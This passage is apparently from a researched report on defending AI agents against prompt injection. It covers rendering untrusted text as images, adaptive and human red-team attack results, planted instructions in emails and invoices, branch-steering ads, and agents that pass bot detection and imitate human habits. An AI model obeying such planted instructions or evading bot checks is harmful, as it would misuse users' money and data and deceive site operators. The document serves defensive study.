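Turning the untrusted text into speech also lowered the attack success rate on DirectInject, from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and do not recommend using it in practice.

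### Attackers who work on the pictures

The researchers then used three kinds of adaptive attacker. One program used reinforcement learning to improve a short addition to an existing attack text. Another used a language model to write and revise whole attack texts. Seven professional testers spent 144 hours attacking banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. The programs optimised their attacks separately for typed and pictured text, and the testers could try both.

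Zhang and colleagues pooled the attacks from all three sources and replayed them against six models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. If any attack in the pool worked on a case, they counted that case as a success for the attacker:

| Model | Typed | Pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
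| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

This is a severe test. A 9.5% rate means that at least one of hundreds of attacks succeeded in about one case in ten, not that each hostile email has a 9.5% chance of working. The drop for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini is large enough to be convincing, even with fewer than 50 cases per model. The drop for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is a single case each.

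Under its default instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero in the reported trials, often because it put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers therefore measured its starting figure after telling it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Rendering reduced the risk for this less cautious version, and an owner who kept the default instructions would presumably have gained much less.

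Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost nearly all its protection. With the seven fixed attacks, rendering text as pictures had cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 90.0% to 49.2%. The reinforcement-learning attacks on DirectInject give some idea of how attackers closed the gap. They worked 92.9% of the time as typed text and 14.3% of the time when the researchers drew the same attacks as pictures. Attacks optimised for pictures worked 56.1% of the time. The same method almost never worked against GPT-5.4 mini, where success fell from 86.7% for typed text to 1.0% for attacks optimised for pictures.

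### What rendering costs

Rendering lowered the success rates of three models by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points on customer-service tasks, where agents look up bookings and diagnose faults. Two models had larger drops on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents must fix real software faults. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%.

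To edit a file, these agents have to quote the existing code exactly, so a single misread character makes the edit fail. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of edits that failed because the quoted code didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. The agent could try again, which explains why it lost only nine tasks. Haiku had similar trouble with long numbers. On AgentDojo's pages, it got 99.4% of all words right, but only 92.7% of items such as account numbers, amounts and web addresses.

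Misread account numbers could also make the defence look better than it is, because a transfer to the wrong account doesn't count as a successful attack under AgentDojo's strict rules. But when Zhang and colleagues counted attempted transfers and similar near misses as successes in the test with fixed attacks, the attack success rates for text shown as pictures rose by no more than 6.2 points.

Rendering also raised the cost of using the models by 26% to 55%, because providers charge more for a picture than for the short text it replaces.

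Showing models text as images can lower their scores more on questions that require combining information than on simple ones. In November 2026, *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* tested six models on typed and pictured versions of 191 documents. On the documents' original questions, the models kept 93% to 102% of their typed-text scores. On questions that required two separate passages, Qwen3-VL-8B kept 62% and GPT-5-nano 89%, while three of the other four lost nothing.

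### When the protection holds

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* also tested three harmless instructions that stood in for attacks. One told the model to add a marker after its answer, another to put the answer in a certain format, and the third to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. These are the attack success rates for four of the models, with typed text first and pictured text second:

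| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0.0% | 72.1% → 0.0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0.0% |

A developer who tested Qwen only with added markers would conclude that rendering worked very well, even though the model still gave the attacker's answer in more than three-quarters of the cases in the last column. Gemini had the opposite weakness, and an average over all three instructions would hide both problems.

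The result also depended on how the software drew the page. With Qwen, increasing the type size from 20 to 32 raised the success rate of replacement attacks by over 25 percentage points, and so did widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels. Small type and low resolution therefore added to the protection, but the coarsest setting also lowered Qwen's score on ordinary questions from 48.7 to 42.2. The same trade-off limits blurring and shrinking.

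Attackers who could try several wordings often regained the success they had lost when text was turned into pictures. In a version of the test that put the instruction on its own page, Qwen added the marker 37 points less often for pictures than for typed text when the attacker had one try, but only 3 points less often after eight tries. Gemini's advantage from pictures on markers and formatting also mostly disappeared, but GPT-5-nano remained much safer with pictures through all eight tries. The pooled attacks on Pictionary also overwhelmed one model but left others with substantial protection.

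The models could have misread the pictured instructions, or read them and not obeyed. The most informative comparison gave Qwen the same documents in three forms. Qwen followed the marker and formatting instructions 71.0% of the time as typed text, 1.1% as pictures, and 41.8% as text extracted from the pictures by OCR, mistakes included. Reading errors may therefore account for some of the drop, but most of the protection disappeared when Qwen received the same imperfect text as characters.

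Gemini's behaviour fits this explanation. It could copy out more than 90% of the marker and formatting instructions shown as pictures, but followed only 38% of the marker instructions and 58% of the formatting ones. When the user gave it permission to follow instructions in the document, it followed all of them, whether typed or pictured.

The researchers also prevented the rest of Qwen's input from drawing on the typed instruction, which stopped every attack. Doing the same to the part of a picture that contained the instruction hardly helped, and marker attacks still worked 47% of the time, down from 53%. The vision part of the model had already spread information about the instruction across the page before the language part received the picture. A defence that finds a suspicious line and makes the model ignore only that region may therefore fail, unless it removes the line before the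 vision part processes the page.

### Where the gap comes from

Models learn to follow instructions mainly in a late stage of training called instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good responses. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to most of these requests being typed, and Chen and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the difficulty of image attacks in *Repeat-After-Me*. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such training mixture. About 40% of it is text alone, which the developers use to anchor instruction following, and the visual perception data include OCR, documents and charts.

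To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues compared four openly available models before and after instruction tuning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the attack success rate rose from 2.4% to 69.0% with typed text, but only from 0% to 4.8% with pictures. The other three models also became more vulnerable to typed attacks than to attacks in pictures. But InternVL3.5-38B already had a large gap before instruction tuning, at 50.0% with typed text and 2.4% with pictures. Instruction tuning seems to widen the gap, but something earlier in training must sometimes contribute.

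The researchers then tried to close the gap. They turned 12,379 harmless instructions into pictures and trained three models to respond to them, using fewer than 200 training steps per model. Although the training data contained no attacks, the success rate of attacks presented as pictures rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on all three models. The researchers didn't train a comparison group on the same instructions as typed text, so some of the increase might come from extra instruction training of any kind. Still, the result is strong evidence that an owner can't assume the gap will remain when a model changes.

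### How ordinary training could close it

Training a model to operate a computer could have the same effect by accident. To install a program or fill in a form, an agent often has to follow directions it sees only in a screenshot, such as an instruction to accept the terms before continuing. Training that rewards finished tasks will also reward following those directions. Zhang and colleagues expect such training to reduce the gap, but this is still a prediction. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested planted text on phone screens but left out models built specially for operating screens, so its results can't show whether the prediction is right.

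Developers also have reasons to deliberately make agents more responsive to instructions in images. A delivery robot should stop at a sign warning of wet paint or a closed road, even if its user never mentioned one. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with better perception tended to respond more to helpful and misleading instructions alike. In one comparison, GPT-4o followed 65.0% of the helpful instructions and 8.0% of the misleading ones, while GPT-5 followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones and none of the misleading ones. The researchers improved GPT-5's results without retraining it, by adding one agent to report what the signs said and another to judge whether to follow them. GPT-5 then followed 97.0% of the helpful instructions and still none of the misleading ones.

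Accuracy is a third source of pressure. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions as typed text and as pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems when they were typed, but 30.7% when both the problems and the task instruction were in a picture. Accuracy fell mainly because models tended to skip the working when they received a picture. Light training on the pictures paired with the models' own worked answers to the typed versions raised accuracy on pictures to at least the level for typed text.

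Sun and colleagues were studying models' ability and did not test prompt injection. But this improvement works by teaching a model to treat pictured text more like typed text, and any customer who uploads scanned documents would want it. A developer could therefore weaken Pictionary without having heard of it.

### Text that is already in a picture

Pictionary works only on untrusted text that arrives as characters. It doesn't help with a screenshot, a scanned letter or a photograph, because the planted instruction is already in a picture. An agent that works only from screenshots therefore gets no benefit from it. That agent's measured attack success rate already includes the effect of any protection from the modality gap.

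That protection can be considerable against unsophisticated attacks. Chen and colleagues found that, on three commercial models, earlier methods of planting instructions in images worked at most 18% of the time, while their own adaptive attack worked at least 47% of the time. The earlier attacks apparently failed partly because nobody had developed an effective method for images.

An attacker who can send both text and pictures may do better than with text alone. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an agent that people can connect to a chat channel, and tried to make it overwrite its own settings. Typed attacks never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked 32% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a hostile picture raised the success rate to 90% on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pictionary would render the typed part of such a message but leave the hostile picture untouched, so an owner who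 uses it still needs another defence against hostile pictures.

### A useful layer, or another CAPTCHA

There is a good case for using Pictionary today with some models. It requires no retraining, and it greatly reduced successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, even when skilled people attacked the pictures directly. If models get better at reading pictures, that doesn't automatically defeat Pictionary, as it would a defence based on blur, and it should make the agent's own work more accurate. An agent's owner can also check whether the gap still exists before switching to a new model.

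This last point is an important difference from CAPTCHAs, whose operators don't control the programs that try to read them. Attackers can still narrow the modality gap by finding better wording, as they did with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but changes to the model itself come from its developer.

In the longer run, though, the modality gap could narrow, much as the gap behind distorted text did. It exists because of how developers currently train models, and they have commercial reasons to change that. The owner of an agent that runs on a commercial model usually has no say in the model's training and may not learn that the gap has narrowed. Owners would therefore be unwise to rely on rendering alone, or to assume that results for one version of a model apply to the next.

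Training could also reduce the need for the gap. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to ignore instructions in untrusted data, using only typed examples. They then attacked it with the adaptive image method from *Repeat-After-Me*, allowing up to 1,600 attempts per case. No attack succeeded for any of the three goals, while success rates were 77% to 100% against the original model and a version with an earlier form of this training. The new model still answered 95.2% of ordinary questions about documents correctly, compared with 96.0% for the original.

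Those attacks were not designed to defeat the new training, so a different attack might succeed more often. Adaptive typed attacks still succeeded in up to 13.3% of cases. Rendering the text as an image might reduce that rate further, but the researchers did not test the two defences together.

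## Defences that do not depend on what a machine can read

Many websites no longer rely on a puzzle to keep programs out. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, searched the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites for four bot-detection services and found at least one on 35,786. Two-thirds of those sites used Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which never shows the visitor a test. Similarly, an agent's owner can limit what the agent can do after reading a planted instruction, instead of trying to stop the agent from reading it.

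### Scoring the visit

ReCAPTCHA v3 tracks a visitor's behaviour and browser, then scores the visit from 0.0 (probably a program) to 1.0 (probably a person). Each site's operator decides how to use the score, and the default is to accept anything above 0.5. Cloudflare's Turnstile checks in the background whether the browser looks genuine. According to an article from United Nations University, it also makes the browser solve a cryptographic puzzle that is invisible to the visitor.

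Scoring has held up better than puzzles against paid solving services. Seven services passed every reCAPTCHA v2 test that Ousat and colleagues gave them, but averaged only 23% on the score-based v3. The services produce their answers outside the visitor's browser session, so the answers probably lack the history that v3 checks.

An agent controls its own browser. Ousat and colleagues ran four openly available agents in several browser set-ups, 20 times per combination. ReCAPTCHA v3 gave the agents a score of 0.1 in every browser that lacked a long record of ordinary use. In a browser with such a record and an established account, the same agents scored between 0.7 and 1.0, and the few failures occurred when an agent didn't finish filling in the form. Changing the language model affected how often the agents completed the form but not whether v3 accepted them.

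The v3 score apparently reflected whether the browser had a trustworthy history, rather than whether a person was using it at that moment. Sites can't solve this by raising the threshold, because genuine visitors score in the same range. Turnstile's decisions depended more on how each agent operated the browser, and it admitted one agent in every set-up and another in none. The experiment used only a few test pages and desktop Chrome, and it doesn't show how long an account would keep its good score if it were used for large-scale abuse.

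In *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal, the founders of the bot detection company Roundtable, tested five systems on 150 visits each by simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's own product did best, and the two systems that rely mainly on device and network signals, Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro, did worst.

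In one of these tests, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent got past reCAPTCHA v3 while filling in a sign-up form. Roundtable ran all the programs in their default configurations, so someone determined to evade a particular system would probably do better.

*Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports a more extreme result from another vendor, Resemble AI. Six existing tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents, and Resemble's own product caught at least 98.8%. Resemble gave no sample size and did not say how many people its product wrongly flags. The 98.8% means little without that second figure, since a product that blocked everyone would catch 100%. Roundtable did not measure how many people were wrongly flagged either.

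Traffic statistics can't show how many agents get through, because detection systems count only visitors that identify themselves or match a known pattern (Fortune, 2026). Many sites don't stop even the obvious ones. In a survey by the bot-protection company DataDome, 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten test programs (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

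### How people and agents carry out a task

People and agents can reach the same answer in different ways. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 tasks to 97 people and to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks included picture CAPTCHAs, memory tests and gambling games, and each took less than a minute. The agents scored about as well as people on 13 of them.

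For those 13 tasks, a classifier given only the final scores did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55. (The AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent, so guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier given details of how each participant worked reached 0.88. On the picture CAPTCHAs, for example, people and agents were equally accurate but clicked the squares in different patterns.

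The researchers then tried to train the difference away on three decision tasks. One group of models learned to copy individual human choices. Another group also learned to match people's overall habits, such as how often they repeat a choice that has just paid off. These are the average shares of runs that a classifier mistook for a person's:

| Training | Judged on the habits used in training | Judged on other habits in the same task | Judged on a different task |
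|---|---|---|---|
| Copy human choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Copy choices and match habits | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Commercial models without habit training passed as human in at most 20% of runs, while the largest model with it passed in 90.5%. An attacker who knows what the site measures can therefore close the gap with humans almost completely. The training carried over poorly to other tasks, so the defender can respond by measuring something new. Similarly, hCaptcha says it quickly discards or changes any type of puzzle that programs begin to solve.

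This protection depends on keeping secret which habits the site measures, so Von Ahn and colleagues would not have called it a CAPTCHA. The site can easily replace the secret, as Carlini and colleagues require, but it gives away a little information each time it accepts or rejects a visit. Ousat and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program learned from reCAPTCHA v3's scores and eventually evaded it up to 99.6% of the time. Three of the four people who wrote the study on habits, including Hardy and Agrawal, work for a company called Proof of Human, so they probably have a commercial interest in the approach.

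### Credentials and costs

Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to something that an attacker can't easily move from one machine to another. With device attestation, a phone or computer uses a service run by a company such as Google or Apple to prove to a site that it is genuine. This doesn't show that a person is operating the device. An attacker can still automate a real phone, but has to get one first, and the site may then block it.

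Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol mentioned in *aCAPTCHA* (2026), lets an agent identify itself by signing its requests with a cryptographic key. The site checks the signature to learn who is responsible for the agent. Better vision or imitation won't help an attacker forge a signature, but an attacker who steals the key can sign with it. A hostile program can also omit the signature and pose as a person, so signing is more useful for admitting known agents than for finding hidden ones.

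Cloudflare is working with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify on Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which would let both people and bots show that their traffic isn't malicious. The design aims to do this without tracking users (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*). PACT was not yet in use at the end of July 2026. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, argues that it forces sites to ask separately whether a visitor is a person and whether an agent has permission to be there, which they had always treated as one question.

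A credential adds to an attacker's costs only if it wears out. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a trusted account or device costs F and is good for m successes before the site blocks it. The average cost of a success is then

c/p + F/m

If an account costs $10 and lasts for 10,000 successes, it adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each success. A rate limit that retires the account after 20 successes raises this to 50 cents. Ousat and colleagues reused one established profile across different agents and test pages, which corresponds to a very large number of successes per account. A rate limit works whether the visitor is a person or a program, but it has to count uses of something expensive to replace.

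Computational puzzles make every visitor's browser do a calculation before the site responds, which raises an attacker's costs. They don't depend on any difference between people and machines, but they are a weak deterrent by themselves. If a processor core rents for 4 cents an hour, ten seconds of calculation costs an attacker about 11 cents per 1,000 visits. To raise that to $1, a site would have to keep each visitor waiting for 90 seconds, and longer on an old phone.

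### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Separating instructions from data, an old idea in computer security, is the closest thing to a guarantee for agents. Operating systems can mark each area of memory either as instructions that the computer may run or as data that a program may change, but not both. This blocks attacks that insert instructions disguised as data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a language model normally receives instructions and data mixed together.

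The programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) recounts. The planner chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text, while the reader sees untrusted text but can't use tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on this by having the planner write a complete program before the reader sees any untrusted text.

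Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from their landlord. An attacker has got into the landlord's email account and added a line to the invoice telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements.

1. The planner receives only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the landlord's latest email, extract the amount and the account number, and pay that amount into that account.
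2. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and passes it to the reader.
3. The reader may obey the planted line, but all it can do is return an amount and an account number.
4. The interpreter labels both values as untrusted because they came from an email.
5. Before paying, the interpreter applies a rule, for instance that money may go only to accounts the user has already saved. If the account number isn't one of them, it stops.

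The program has no step for forwarding anything, so the planted line can't make the agent send the bank statements anywhere. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity, which means that only the trusted plan determines which actions the agent can take. It would hold even if the reader could read every word perfectly and followed every instruction.

Control-flow integrity alone would not protect the user's money. The attacker could replace the account number without including the instruction, and the agent would carry out the correct plan with the wrong number. Preventing this requires the labels and the rule in the last two steps, which together are a form of information-flow control. If the rule is missing or too permissive, the payment still goes through.

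FIDES, a related system that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* credits to Microsoft, plans one step at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes how it works. Once a planner has read untrusted data, its later actions are suspect, so the system has to restrict its tools. FIDES avoids this by putting a result in a sealed variable, which the planner can refer to without seeing its contents, whenever reading the result would lower the conversation's trust level. *The LLMbda Calculus* says that CaMeL and FIDES both report strong results on AgentDojo.

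A simpler rule is to permanently remove the agent's dangerous tools as soon as it reads anything untrusted. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof-checking program to prove that this makes any plan "relatively secure", meaning that the agent leaks nothing it wouldn't also leak if its model always ignored untrusted instructions. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. The rule also makes the agent less useful. In the example above, the agent could no longer pay once it had opened the invoice.

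Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions it finds in data, which this separation forbids. For example, a user might ask an agent to install a program by following an online guide. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that a flexible agent has to follow some of these instructions when it uses what it reads on a page to learn an unfamiliar service or follow links. The paper concludes that separation would prevent many prompt injections but probably not all.

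### Planning without seeing the screen

Screen-reading agents are harder to protect in this way because they normally look at the screen before every action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planner write branches in advance for everything it might encounter. The planner's program has the reader describe the screen, uses the description to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cookie notice is showing, and follows the matching branch.

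The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo, where the tools return structured data. About half of each program consisted of fallback steps that never ran.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the separation. That is a large loss, although small open models improved by up to 19%, apparently because the careful planning helped them. Blurring can cause as large a loss, as the purifier tests on documents and web pages showed, but it offers no guarantee.

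The attacker can still mislead the reader, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their example, an advertisement looks like a cookie notice. The planner has included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site without departing from the approved plan. The researchers tried checking the reader's answers against the page's code or a second model, but for each check they devised an attack that exposed its weakness. Rules like the one about saved bank accounts are hard to write here because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning.

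*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a system that restricts which parts of a site an agent can reach, using the site's approved map for agents if it has one. COBRA also stores a short fingerprint of the description the user approved. If the description changes, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one, and COBRA asks for approval again. Security then depends less on how well the agent reads the page and more on whoever writes and approves the map.

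### Permissions and approvals

Owners can also limit the damage without changing how the agent plans. The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its task needs. An agent that compares hotel prices doesn't need to send email, and one that buys groceries might have a card with a $100 monthly limit. With that card, fraudulent purchases could cost the user no more than $100 a month, even if every attack worked. The limit doesn't prevent other harms, such as the agent revealing the user's address.

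Some tasks require dangerous powers, and for these the agent can ask the user before it acts. If an attack leads the agent to request a payment with probability p, and the user wrongly approves such requests with probability a, the attack succeeds with probability p × a. Asking therefore cuts the risk by 90% if the user approves one bad request in ten, but doesn't reduce it if the user always clicks "yes". The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that a is not reliably small, and it probably grows when the agent asks often. There seem to be no good measurements of how people respond to these requests.

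If the agent's model writes the request, a planted instruction may have influenced the wording. Ordinary software can instead show the actual recipient, amount or web address. This could help with the AdaptiveVPI notices, because the user would see where the button leads, but only if they recognise that the address is strange.

### Training agents to ignore instructions

Developers also train models to prioritize the user's instructions over anything they read while working, as SecPO did. This protection doesn't weaken as the model's perception improves, because it affects what the model does with text after reading it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that such training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and notes that researchers have mostly tested it on models alone rather than on working agents.

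Anthropic's published figures for 2026 suggest rapid improvement. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If the attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the model must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others.

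In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The tests also differ from the one in February, so the figures don't show how much the model improved.

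Anthropic also tested its browser extension against an internal attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. PYMNTS reports that the attacker succeeded 1% of the time and describes this as a meaningful risk. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Even at these low rates, an owner whose agent can make bank transfers would need limits and approvals.

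### What would make each defence fail

These defences rest on different assumptions, so different events would defeat them:

| What goes wrong | Defences it would defeat | What the defender can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Machines see better | Distorted text, blurred or shrunken screenshots | Distort more, at the cost of legitimate reading |
| Machines imitate people better | Behavioural scores, tests of how a visitor works | Measure different habits |
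| Somebody steals or shares a credential | Trusted accounts, attestation, signed identity, tokens | Revoke it, and limit how often each one works |
| The design contains an error | Separate planners, information-flow rules, limited permissions | Correct the plan, rule or permission |
| A user approves carelessly | Confirmation requests | Ask less often and show the real action |

Training doesn't fit neatly into the table. It fails when an attacker finds an approach that training didn't prepare the model for, and the developer can then train the model on that approach too.

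Failures also spread differently in the two kinds of defence. A new vision model can weaken every defence that relies on machines misreading images at about the same time, and nobody can recall the model once its weights are public. A stolen key exposes the sites that accept it until its owner revokes it. A careless approval affects one user, and a spending limit can cap the loss. A design error may expose everyone who uses the system, but a correction still works when models get better at reading.
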